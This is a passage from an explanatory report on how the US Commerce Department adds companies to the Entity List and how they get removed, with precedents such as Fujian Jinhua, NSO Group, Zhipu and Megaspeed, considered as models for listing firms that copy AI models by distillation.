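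The final decision counts as consent to publication by all the agencies, including any that voted no. BIS then drafts the amendment for the Federal Register. Supplement No. 5 gives BIS no deadline for publishing it, so Commerce can hold up a listing that the other departments have approved. In June 2026, DeepSeek was one of more than 100 companies in that position, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Lutnick for the delay over Megaspeed, saying Commerce "had the pen".

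The 30 days also start only when the chair circulates a proposal, and an investigation can take much longer. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, but the listing came 17 months later.

BIS can act faster by sending an exporter an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement and can rest on the same evidence that would justify a listing. An official can also notify the exporter orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days. The requirement binds only the exporters BIS has notified, and the committee can list the company later.

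### What the notice reveals

The Federal Register notice gives the new entry, the section of the EAR on which the committee relied, and the reasons for the listing, which usually take a sentence or two. In March 2023 BIS listed the Nicaraguan National Police as "responsible for or complicit in" serious human rights abuses, or as having engaged in them directly or indirectly. It gave no dates, incidents or evidence. The same notice gave one sentence of explanation for all five Chinese electronics companies it listed. BIS did not say which agency had proposed any of the listings or how the committee members had voted.

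The committee's evidence can include intelligence reports, which BIS does not publish. A former government employee who had worked on license reviews warned BIS in 2007 that much of this intelligence was poor or outdated. The commenter wanted the committee to use only reports less than two years old and certified by the Director of National Intelligence. BIS answered that such limits would be arbitrary and might exclude reliable information, and it left the committee to judge each report.

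### Getting off the list

A listed party can write to the committee's chair and ask for its entry to be removed or changed. BIS may remove a party that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. This test suits a company that has reformed better than one that says it never did anything wrong. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring software, persuaded BIS in 2024 that it had reformed.

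The agencies vote on a removal request under the same 30-day limit, but removal requires a unanimous vote. Three departments can therefore list a company over the objection of a fourth, and any one department can later block its removal. A department that favors removal can escalate the case, but the company can neither escalate it nor appeal within the Commerce Department. The chair's reply must state the decision and that it is final, but Supplement No. 5 does not require it to give reasons.

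According to an FAQ by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee also reviews the list every year without waiting for requests. It checks whether the grounds for each listing still apply and whether names and addresses are correct.

### Esquel's case

Changji Esquel Textile runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang and belongs to the Esquel group, a family-owned clothing manufacturer based in Hong Kong. In July 2020 BIS listed the mill and ten other Chinese companies, and accused the mill of using forced labor by members of Muslim minorities. The company denied it, cited clean audits and asked to be taken off the list. In July 2021 it sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have lifted the listing while the lawsuit continued.

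At the end of that month the End-User Review Committee decided to remove the mill from the list, subject to conditions, and the court called off its hearing on the injunction. But in late August the mill was still listed, and the government could not say when it would be removed. Just Style's *Esquel workers globally pay price for US shoddy enforcement action* reported Esquel's statement that the two sides had been unable to reach a resolution. Esquel then asked the court to reschedule the hearing, which took place in September.

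A company that wants to challenge a federal agency usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence. But Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from this review. Esquel was left with a claim that the listing was *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the agency's legal powers. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts was not enough to win such a claim, so Esquel had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its authority and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory".

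Esquel had a reasonable argument from the text. In section 1754(a)(2) of the 2018 Act, Congress told Commerce to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten US national security and foreign policy "pursuant to the policy set forth in" section 1752(2)(A). That paragraph covers weapons proliferation, destabilizing arms purchases, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph, 1752(2)(D). Esquel argued that Congress had allowed listings only for the concerns in paragraph (A), and forced labor in a textile mill was not one of them.

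In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. et al v. Raimondo et al*, Judge Walton (2021) refused the injunction Changji Esquel sought, and the federal appeals court in Washington affirmed his decision in July 2022. Judge Katsas (2022), writing for the appeals court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, relied on section 1754(a)(16), which requires Commerce to take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the Act unless the law prohibits it. He reasoned that listing a human rights abuser carries out the Act because one of the Act's stated purposes is to carry out US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights.

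Katsas then found that Congress had required a list for the concerns in paragraph (A) but had not forbidden listings for other reasons. Esquel's lawyers had made this harder to dispute by conceding that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers. If Commerce could do that, it was hard to see why it could not put the same names on its existing list.

Esquel replied that this reading made section 1754(a)(2) pointless, since Commerce could list anyone under the catch-all provision. Katsas answered that Commerce must list parties for the concerns in paragraph (A), while the catch-all lets it decide whether to list others. He also said that courts owe the executive extra deference on foreign policy and national security. Walton had also pointed out that BIS was listing parties on wider grounds before 2018, for example over Russian actions that undermined democratic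 institutions in Ukraine, and that Congress had kept the existing regulations in force.

Esquel also argued that BIS had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. Walton found that the regulation does not oblige BIS to disclose those facts to a listed company, and that BIS had given forced labor as its reason anyway. Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an *ultra vires* claim at all. Even if it could, he wrote, a court in such a review should not "flyspeck" the agency's findings or explanation. A listed company therefore has almost no way to make a court check the specific facts that BIS must have.

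Katsas called Esquel's case a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt. Global Labor Justice-International Labor Rights Forum, a labor rights group that had supported the government in court, welcomed the ruling. Its lawyer Spencer Nelson described the case in *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker* as the first challenge to using the list for human rights.

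The ruling matters for AI because the mill's alleged conduct, forced labor, did not involve exports or the misuse of American goods. The Act gives human rights as only one example of the foreign policy that export controls may serve, so the same reasoning could support a listing for other conduct that the government considers contrary to US foreign policy. A listing for copying AI models would be harder to justify than one for forced labor, because the Act mentions human rights but not copying.

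The courts ruled only that Esquel was unlikely to win, which was enough to refuse an injunction. They did not decide its constitutional due process claim, because Esquel had not relied on it when asking for the injunction. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. This probably won't help listed companies much, because Katsas applied a test that favors the government even more than *Chevron*.

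### Is the process fair?

The complaints are older than Esquel's lawsuit. One commenter on the 2007 proposal thought the rule was imprecise and the process dubious. BIS responded by pointing to the requirement of specific facts, the number of departments involved and the right to escalate. It also added Supplement No. 5 to at least show the public how the committee works. These safeguards may well stop one department from pursuing a grudge, but they do not give the company a chance to correct a mistake before the vote.

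Congress exempted BIS from having to give notice of a listing or invite comments before it takes effect. There is a good practical reason for this, since a company that knew a listing was coming could stock up on American parts while BIS considered its objections. But that only justifies delaying the hearing until after the listing, and the company does not get one then either.

The need for secrecy justifies the short notices better than it justifies the weak review by the courts. A detailed notice could expose an informant or an intercepted message, but judges can examine sensitive evidence in private. A case that Walton cited shows how much the kind of review matters. In March 2021 another judge in the same court temporarily stopped the Defense Department from treating Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a Chinese military company. That judge could review the decision under the Administrative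 Procedure Act, so he examined the department's evidence and found it too thin.

The government's other defense is that a listing only imposes a license requirement. In 2008 BIS argued that this was more flexible than a denial order and less disruptive than controls on a whole country. The committee can tailor each entry, and exporters can apply for a license. For Changji Esquel, though, BIS offered case-by-case review only for items needed to detect, identify or treat infectious disease. It would presumptively deny licenses for most other goods, so applying was of little use to a mill that needed spare parts.

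A license also could not repair the rest of the damage Esquel described, which included a harmed reputation, lost market share and forced layoffs. BIS advises American companies to treat any transaction with a listed party as a "red flag", so some customers and suppliers are likely to leave even when they could legally keep doing business with the listed company. Walton wrote that he was "not unsympathetic" to these harms, but he did not have to weigh them once Esquel's legal argument had failed.

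## Has anyone been listed for stealing technology or for misusing software?

The Esquel ruling left the End-User Review Committee with so much discretion that its past decisions are the best guide to how it might treat a company that copied an AI model. The closest precedent for theft is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that BIS listed in October 2018, two days before prosecutors publicly accused it of conspiring to steal American designs. BIS did not mention theft in its notice, although almost everyone understood the listing to be about it. The closest precedent for misused software is NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company that BIS listed in 2021.

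### Micron's memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips hold the data a computer is working on. In 2018 Micron Technology, of Idaho, was the only American company that made them, and it held 20 to 25 percent of a world market worth nearly $50 billion. The Chinese government had named DRAM a national priority, and in 2016 it set up and paid for Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit solely to make DRAM chips.

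The Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018) summarizes an indictment alleging that Micron's designs reached Jinhua's project through United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Stephen Chen, who ran a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC almost immediately. There he arranged a deal under which Jinhua would provide the money, UMC would supply the DRAM technology, and the two would share the technology. Chen also recruited former colleagues from Micron. Prosecutors alleged that two of them, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, brought Micron's trade secrets with them, and that Wang had downloaded more than 900 confidential files before he left. Chen later became Jinhua's president and took charge of its factory.

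Micron sued Jinhua and UMC in December 2017. On September 27, 2018, a federal grand jury in San Francisco indicted both companies and the three men. The charges were still sealed when the listing took effect on October 30. Softpedia (2018) and other outlets reported them when they were unsealed on November 1.

### How Commerce described the harm

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) gives only the committee's conclusion that Jinhua posed a "significant risk" of becoming involved in activities that could harm US national security. BIS required a license for everything subject to the EAR, removed all license exceptions and set a presumption of denial. The notice does not mention Micron, trade secrets or memory chips.

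The Department of Commerce explained the listing in a press release, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018). Jinhua was close to finishing a large DRAM factory, and the department said its output, "in light of the likely U.S.-origin technology", threatened the long-term survival of the American companies that supply such chips for military systems. Lawder (2018), in the Reuters report *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, described the worry that Jinhua could flood the market with cheap chips and drive American makers out of business, and that the military would then lose a supplier.

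In this argument, the allegedly stolen technology appears only as "likely U.S.-origin technology", a phrase that doesn't indicate how Jinhua got it. The argument concerns harm to the US military through its supply chain, and Micron's loss matters because it might lead to that harm. BIS had a practical reason to be discreet, because the indictment was still under seal when an official signed the notice on October 25. But this framing also fits the legal standard better than an accusation of theft would. A private company's lost profits are not, on their own, a matter of national security or foreign policy, so Commerce had to connect Micron's losses to one of them.

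It would be harder to argue that copying an AI model threatens the military's supply. Micron was the only American maker of DRAM, so the government could easily argue that the military might lose its domestic supplier. Several American companies develop advanced AI models, and a cheap Chinese copy of one of them would not obviously drive them all out of business. The government would probably have to rely on a different harm, such as a foreign military benefiting from the copied abilities.

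### UMC's guilty plea and Jinhua's acquittal

UMC settled first, pleading guilty in October 2020 to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, according to a company statement (UMC, 2020). Prosecutors dropped the original indictment against it, including the allegation of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. UMC paid a $60 million fine, then the second largest in a criminal trade-secret case, accepted three years' probation and promised to help the government against Jinhua.

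The Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* sets out the facts UMC admitted. UMC had made logic chips to its customers' designs but had never made DRAM. When its IT department found Micron's files on Ho's computer, Chen approved two off-network laptops so that staff could keep using the files without the IT department noticing. Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules for its DRAM. During a search by the Taiwanese authorities, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The authorities recovered only one of the two off-network laptops.

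Jinhua went to trial without a jury, and Judge Maxine Chesney found the company not guilty on February 27, 2024. She ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated the Micron data that had allegedly passed through UMC, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Jinhua welcomed the verdict and said it had always obeyed the law and respected intellectual property, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service. Micron and Jinhua had already agreed in December 2023 to drop all claims against each other.

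The plea and the acquittal are consistent, because UMC admitted that it had possessed a stolen secret, while the government could not prove that UMC's Chinese partner had committed a crime. A similar problem could arise in a distillation case if the laboratory bought its access or data through intermediaries. It might be fairly easy to show that somebody had collected a model's answers in bulk against the owner's rules, but much harder to show that a particular company had ordered the collection or knew where its data came from.

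*Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024), a Bloomberg report carried by Caixin, called the verdict a setback for the Justice Department's campaign against Chinese theft of intellectual property. The department has convicted many individuals in such cases but has rarely prosecuted Chinese companies, and it has since had to give up another case against one. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the American law firm Sidley, describes how prosecutors won disputes with Pangang, a Chinese industrial group, over service of the charges, jurisdiction and immunity. But the government still had to prove its case at trial, and it eventually agreed to a dismissal that bars it from bringing the charges again.

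### Why an acquittal does not undo a listing

A criminal court must find beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant committed a particular crime, but the End-User Review Committee needs only reasonable cause to list a company. When it listed Jinhua, the committee found only a risk that the company would become involved in activities contrary to US national security interests.

The 2024 verdict therefore does not contradict the 2018 finding. The stated reason for the listing was that a state-funded memory factory using American technology would endanger American suppliers, and Judge Chesney decided only that prosecutors had not proved a theft. Jinhua could offer the verdict to the committee as evidence that it should come off the list, but the verdict does not itself remove the entry, and a single agency could still block the removal.

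Micron could settle its own lawsuit, but that would not end the listing, because an American company whose complaint leads to a listing has no right to have it removed. Micron had reason to settle, since the Chinese government had barred its chips from critical infrastructure in China in May 2023, citing cybersecurity concerns. An AI developer that asks the US government to list a foreign rival would be in the same position if it later wanted to settle, or to do business in China.

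Speed is the main advantage of using the Entity List against a company that copies models. BIS restricted Jinhua about a month after the grand jury indicted it and more than five years before the trial ended. The drawback is that the restriction can continue after the government has tried and failed to prove the accusation. I think a continued restriction is easier to defend when the stated reason really is a future risk, as it was for Jinhua, than when the listing in effect punishes a theft that nobody has proved.

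A listing also does not restrict imports from the listed company. The Justice Department sought that restriction separately in November 2018, when it filed a civil suit to stop UMC and Jinhua from exporting to the United States any product made with Micron's trade secrets.

### Spyware: NSO Group and Candiru

Jinhua's alleged misconduct involved secret files stolen from a company. The spyware listings of November 2021 are closer to an AI case in another way, because the objection was to what the software did.

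NSO Group and Candiru are Israeli companies that sell governments software for secretly breaking into phones and computers. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that "investigative information" had shown that they developed and supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it to target officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. As with Jinhua, BIS required a license for all items subject to the EAR, allowed no license exceptions and set a presumption of denial.

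BIS listed the suppliers even though their customers had chosen the targets. It did not allege that either company had broken US export rules or put American parts in its products, and it did not name a customer, a victim or a date. NSO has long said that it sells only to vetted government agencies for use against criminals and terrorists, and it has lobbied in Washington to get off the list. Evidence that it had tightened control over its customers would probably help it more with the committee than an argument about who chose the targets.

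In the same notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also listed Positive Technologies, in Russia, and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy, a Singapore firm also known as COSEINC. BIS said both companies trafficked in cyber exploits, which are tools that use a flaw in software to get into a system. In *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), BIS described the conduct of all four companies as "malicious cyber activities".

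The exploit sellers are a useful comparison for those who supply the means of adversarial distillation, such as a reseller of accounts that the model's owner has banned. BIS treated trade in tools for unauthorized access as enough for a listing, without citing a particular break-in. But distillation does not usually need an exploit. The copier asks questions through an account and the model answers as it would for anyone else, so the access is forbidden by contract but the software works as designed. It is reasonable to doubt that breaking a provider's terms belongs in the same category as hacking an embassy worker's phone.

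BIS seldom lists companies based in allied countries, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. NSO and Candiru reportedly had ties to Unit 8200, part of Israeli intelligence, so listing them risked straining relations with Israel. Washington reportedly gave the Israeli government some warning, and the committee listed both companies anyway. An intermediary in Singapore or Tel Aviv that helped a Chinese laboratory copy a model could therefore not rely on its location for protection, as Megaspeed and the other Southeast Asian companies found in 2026.

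### AI companies and surveillance in Xinjiang

BIS had by then already listed some of China's largest AI companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 Chinese entities, effective October 9, 2019. Twenty were police bodies in the Xinjiang region, including a police college. The other eight were companies:

- SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which develop face recognition and other AI
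- Iflytek, best known for speech recognition
- Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras
- Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin Science and Technology

*The US hits major Chinese AI companies with export controls* (Smolaks, 2019) described SenseTime as the world's most valuable AI startup at the time.

BIS said the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy and the companies were "enabling" those activities. But it gave the same explanation for listing all 28, that they had been implicated in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. BIS did not specify in the notice which company supplied which system to which police force, or whether Iflytek's part in the campaign was similar to Hikvision's.

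The license policy was slightly less strict than Jinhua's. BIS set a policy of case-by-case review for a narrow group of items, including gear that protects people against chemical or biological agents, and a presumption of denial for the rest. It allowed no license exceptions.

The law firm Baker McKenzie thought that BIS appeared to be using the list for the first time against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve items subject to the EAR. The Esquel ruling later supported that step. But BIS did link the listings to American goods in its notice, reasoning that reviewing shipments in advance would help prevent American items from being used in the repression. That argument is sensible for a company that runs face recognition on American chips. It could also apply to a laboratory that copies a model, because the laboratory needs chips to train a new model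 on the answers it has collected.

These listings show that the committee can list an AI company without finding that its technology was stolen or its chips were smuggled. They don't show whether it can list a company for copying, because BIS objected to how the companies' products were used and did not question where their technology came from.

After the listing, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed a joint project with SenseTime, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by WorldECR (2019), a trade journal on export controls. SenseTime stayed in business and found suppliers in China. In October 2025 it signed a partnership with the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon to make its software and Cambricon's hardware work better together, Digitimes reported.

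### Huawei: charges first, then a wider rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Jinhua before the criminal charges against it were public, but it cited criminal charges to explain its listing of Huawei. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), effective May 16, 2019, pointed to a 13-count indictment in a federal court in New York. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had knowingly caused goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without a Treasury license, and had conspired to obstruct the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. Huawei pleaded not guilty. BIS introduced the indictment with the words "to illustrate", so it treated the charges as an example of why it had reasonable cause and did not promise to wait for a verdict.

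An indictment makes a listing easier to explain because it gives the public specific allegations that a grand jury has examined. BIS offered much less about either Jinhua or SenseTime. Indicting a laboratory for stealing a model would help the committee in the same way, although Jinhua's acquittal shows the risk of relying on charges that may fail.

The notice also covered 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 destinations, from Belgium to Vietnam. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them because it found that their relationship with Huawei created a significant risk and that Huawei would probably try to use them to get around its own listing. It did not accuse each affiliate of misconduct. BIS later added 46 more on the same ground. If a laboratory bought access to American models through a string of small companies, BIS could list those companies on the same ground.

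Within days of the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) softened the restrictions by adding a temporary general license to the regulations, which allowed specified dealings with the listed Huawei companies. The original listing covered only goods that were already subject to the EAR, so a foreign factory could still make some chips to the designs of HiSilicon, Huawei's listed chip subsidiary, even if it used American equipment. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) responded with the much tighter Footnote 1 rule for foreign-made goods, which it applied to Huawei and its listed affiliates.

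A plain listing might do little to an AI developer that buys foreign-made hardware or rents its computing. But BIS can do what it did with Huawei, starting with an ordinary entry, seeing how the company gets around it, and then writing a new rule to stop that. It already has such a rule for AI companies in the Footnote 4 designation for advanced computing. However, neither footnote would stop a laboratory from asking an American model questions.

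### How close the precedents come

A listing for copying an AI model would have to describe a foreign company taking American capabilities without permission and explain how that harms national security or foreign policy. Of these cases, only Jinhua has both parts, and even there the government never cited the taking as a ground for the listing. If the committee wanted to list such a company quietly, it could reuse Jinhua's notice almost unchanged, because that notice states a finding of risk but gives no facts. Persuading allies, companies and Congress that the listing was deserved would take more than such a notice, and the other cases would help only in part.

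The table sets out each listing's stated ground beside the conduct behind it. The conduct is as the US government alleged it.

| Listed party | Stated ground | Type of conduct | What it supplies for a model-theft case | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua (October 2018) | Risk to national security. The press release cited a threat to suppliers of military chips | Making chips with an American rival's stolen designs | A state-backed competitor, technology taken from an American company, and harm through cheap competition | Theft as a stated ground. The designs were secret files, whereas a distiller uses answers the model gives to customers |
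| Huawei (May 2019) | Activities contrary to US interests, illustrated by an indictment over Iran | Evading sanctions and obstructing the government | Public charges as the explanation, affiliates listed for their relationship, and a product rule added later | Any copying of technology among the stated grounds |
| SenseTime, Megvii, Iflytek, Hikvision and four other companies (October 2019) | Enabling human rights abuses in Xinjiang | Supplying surveillance technology to the police | AI companies as targets, with no need for American items in the misconduct | A complaint about how the companies got their technology |
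| NSO Group and Candiru (November 2021) | Supplying spyware that governments used against journalists, officials and others | Selling software that customers misused | Misconduct carried out through software, and a supplier held responsible for its customers | An American company as the victim of copying |
| Positive Technologies and COSEINC (November 2021) | Trafficking in cyber exploits | Selling tools for breaking into systems | Unauthorized access as a ground, and a listing for those who supply the means | Access through ordinary accounts, which is how a distiller collects a model's answers |

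## Which AI developers and chip resellers have been listed?

In 2025 BIS listed three Chinese organizations that develop AI models: Zhipu, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing Innovation Wisdom. It accused them of helping the Chinese military and did not list any of them for copying a model. Some press reports in 2026 wrongly said that no Chinese model-maker had ever been on the list. BIS has also listed companies that design AI chips, build servers around them or rent out those servers, mostly over military use or the risk of diversion.

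### The model developers

BIS added ten companies from the Zhipu group to the Entity List on January 16, 2025, four days before the Biden administration left office. Zhipu is a Beijing company that makes large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Its investors have included Alibaba and Tencent, according to Malay Mail. The listed companies are the main one, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, which also trades as Zhipu AI, and related companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

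In its Federal Register (2025) notice, BIS gave the same brief reason for all ten, that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not name a weapon, an army unit, a contract or a Zhipu product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the listing, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), repeats that reason almost word for word.

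Zhipu replied that it had always developed AI to the highest standards of safety, fairness and transparency, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

BIS treated the research itself as the harmful activity, and its explanation could apply to almost any leading Chinese AI laboratory if officials believe the army uses the laboratory's work.

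The other two developers were listed in March 2025. The committee judged that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The academy said it was "shocked that a private non-profit scientific research institution has been added" and asked the US government to withdraw the decision, which it called baseless. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies.

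The accusation against the academy goes further than the one against Zhipu. BIS accused the academy of building models for military use, while it described Zhipu's research by its effect on the Chinese military. The difference could matter for a laboratory that publishes its models, because the Chinese army can download them, so the laboratory might help the army without ever working for it. Commerce also said the academy and Innovation Wisdom had been trying to acquire American technology for China's defense modernization, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. That gave the department a more direct reason to restrict American exports to them.

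SenseTime and Iflytek were on the list before these three companies. BIS added them in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and both have since released their own language models.

### Chip designers

Most companies that design AI chips have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). An ordinary listing may therefore have little effect on a Chinese designer, because the chips it needs come from Taiwan rather than the United States. The Footnote 4 designation addresses this by extending the license requirement to foreign-made chips.

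In October 2023, BIS listed 13 entities for their work on advanced chips and AI and tightened its general chip controls. The entities included Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese designers of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training. The new restrictions barred foundries anywhere in the world from sending chips to the listed companies without a license, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

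Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, came to Washington's attention because a chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor matched one that Sophgo had ordered from TSMC, according to Malay Mail. Huawei had been on the list since 2019, so TSMC could not legally have made the chip for Huawei without a license. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

On the same day as the Zhipu listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 16 companies connected to Sophgo to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore. BIS said they supported the development of advanced chips that help China build weapons and surveillance systems, supplied Chinese public security agencies, and posed a risk of diversion to Huawei. It did not mention the TSMC chip, although that was the best-known evidence of such a risk.

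All 16 Sophgo entries carry the Footnote 4 designation, while none of Zhipu's do. BIS explained in the notice that the Sophgo companies received it for their part in developing advanced chips. Zhipu uses chips to train its models but is not known for designing them.

BIS used two names for one of the companies in the Sophgo notice, which created an extra problem for exporters who screen their customers by name. The company is Chengdu Suanfeng Technology in the explanation of the decision and Chengdu Suanze Technology in the list itself.

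The eleventh company in the Zhipu notice, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics (also known as RSLaser), was further up the supply chain. BIS said the company was helping to develop lithography technology, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, for advanced Chinese chip factories. BIS expected the technology to let China make advanced chips for military use without foreign help.

### Server makers and their successors

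AI chips have to be built into servers before anyone can train a model on them. In 2023, BIS listed the parent company of Inspur, China's largest server maker, but left out many of the subsidiaries through which the group does business. Under the "legally distinct" test, the listing did not automatically extend to them.

Intel and IBM resumed business with Inspur's subsidiaries soon afterwards, according to TechRepublic. One subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information, changed its registered address to a site about two kilometers from the parent's, possibly to avoid the restrictions.

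BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, including one in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware reported that BIS accused the group of illegally obtaining restricted American hardware and building servers for customers, some of them tied to the Chinese military. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American competitor, had already sued Inspur, alleging patent infringement and breaches of US sanctions.

BIS took two years to close the gap. The Affiliates Rule would have closed it on the first day for any subsidiary at least half owned by the parent, but that rule is suspended as of December 2026, so a newly listed group can use the same gap.

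The Affiliates Rule might not have helped in the case of Sugon, a Chinese server and supercomputer maker with military ties. After the United States restricted Sugon in 2019, former executives founded Nettrix using Sugon's technology and customer base, according to TechRepublic, which cites The New York Times. Because the rule is based on ownership, it does not cover a new company in which the listed one holds too few shares, even if the two have many managers and customers in common.

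BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, nearly six years after it acted against Sugon. At the same time it listed Henan Dingxin, Suma Technology and Suma-USI Electronics, which it accused of supporting the development of exascale supercomputers. These machines perform at least a billion billion calculations a second and can simulate aircraft, rockets and nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Hardware, the four companies had supplied Sugon with manufacturing capacity, Intel and Nvidia hardware, and Microsoft software.

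BIS also listed two Chinese companies that month for supplying restricted components to Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon. A trading company can therefore be listed for the goods it supplies, even if it makes nothing.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary

Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, buys Nvidia servers and rents out their computing power. On November 23, 2026, BIS listed it with six other companies, its first additions in about 13 months. The listings took effect that day, when the government released the notice for public inspection, although formal publication was not due until November 25, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The other six were:

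- Swiftdata, Megaspeed's owner, in Singapore
- Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, which BIS listed under Malaysia
- Megaspeed (Thailand)
- Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company

Bot Mutiny reports that every entry covers all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS gave one reason for all seven, the "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips.

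The government had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. According to the official timeline, set out in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June, the month of the officials' inspection in Singapore. The Department of Justice (2026) published that timeline on November 17 in a joint statement with Commerce. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges against Megaspeed.

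Megaspeed says its business is lawful and it complies with US export controls, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

The suspicion is that chips physically went to China, not that Chinese companies rented computing power abroad, which Washington had long allowed. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented foreign hardware supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power. In the same discussion, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were importing AI chips far out of proportion to the size of their economies, and described the region as a smuggling hub.

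Alibaba was one of the Chinese companies that rented computing capacity. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and took some of their assets as security, CNA reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the deal. The person said such arrangements are common between data center firms and their customers. Speedmatrix, which had assets worth about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024, pledged its whole business to Apex.

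Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". BIS did not say publicly what Apex had done. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* says the findings behind the decision are unclear and suggests this may be the first time Washington has listed an Alibaba unit.

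One possible explanation is the security that Apex took. If Megaspeed's companies had failed to deliver, Apex might have been able to claim servers containing chips that Alibaba could not buy directly. That would create a risk of diversion even if Apex had only ever rented. BIS has not offered this explanation, and ordinary lenders hold similar claims over their customers' equipment. Now that Apex is listed, it would need a license to take over any American servers that Speedmatrix pledged, and BIS would presumably refuse to grant one.

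Alibaba's denial would not disprove BIS's stated reason for the listing even if it were true, because it concerns what Apex has done and BIS based the listing on what Apex might do. Alibaba promised to "seek all legal avenues", but after the Esquel ruling a court is unlikely to examine the committee's evidence. A request to the committee would need a unanimous vote to succeed.

The restrictions on Apex do not extend to Alibaba, which is a separate company. The Affiliates Rule would not change this, because it extends a listing to companies the listed party owns, not to its parent.

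Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise the country's data center operators not to provide the seven companies with infrastructure, space or services, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. A US listing does not prevent a Malaysian landlord from renting them a building, so this advice could affect Megaspeed's existing machines more than the listing does. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government would continue its own investigation. Earlier in November, Singapore had complained of only "limited" American help with its inquiry into AI chip deals.

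### The dispute over Footnote 4

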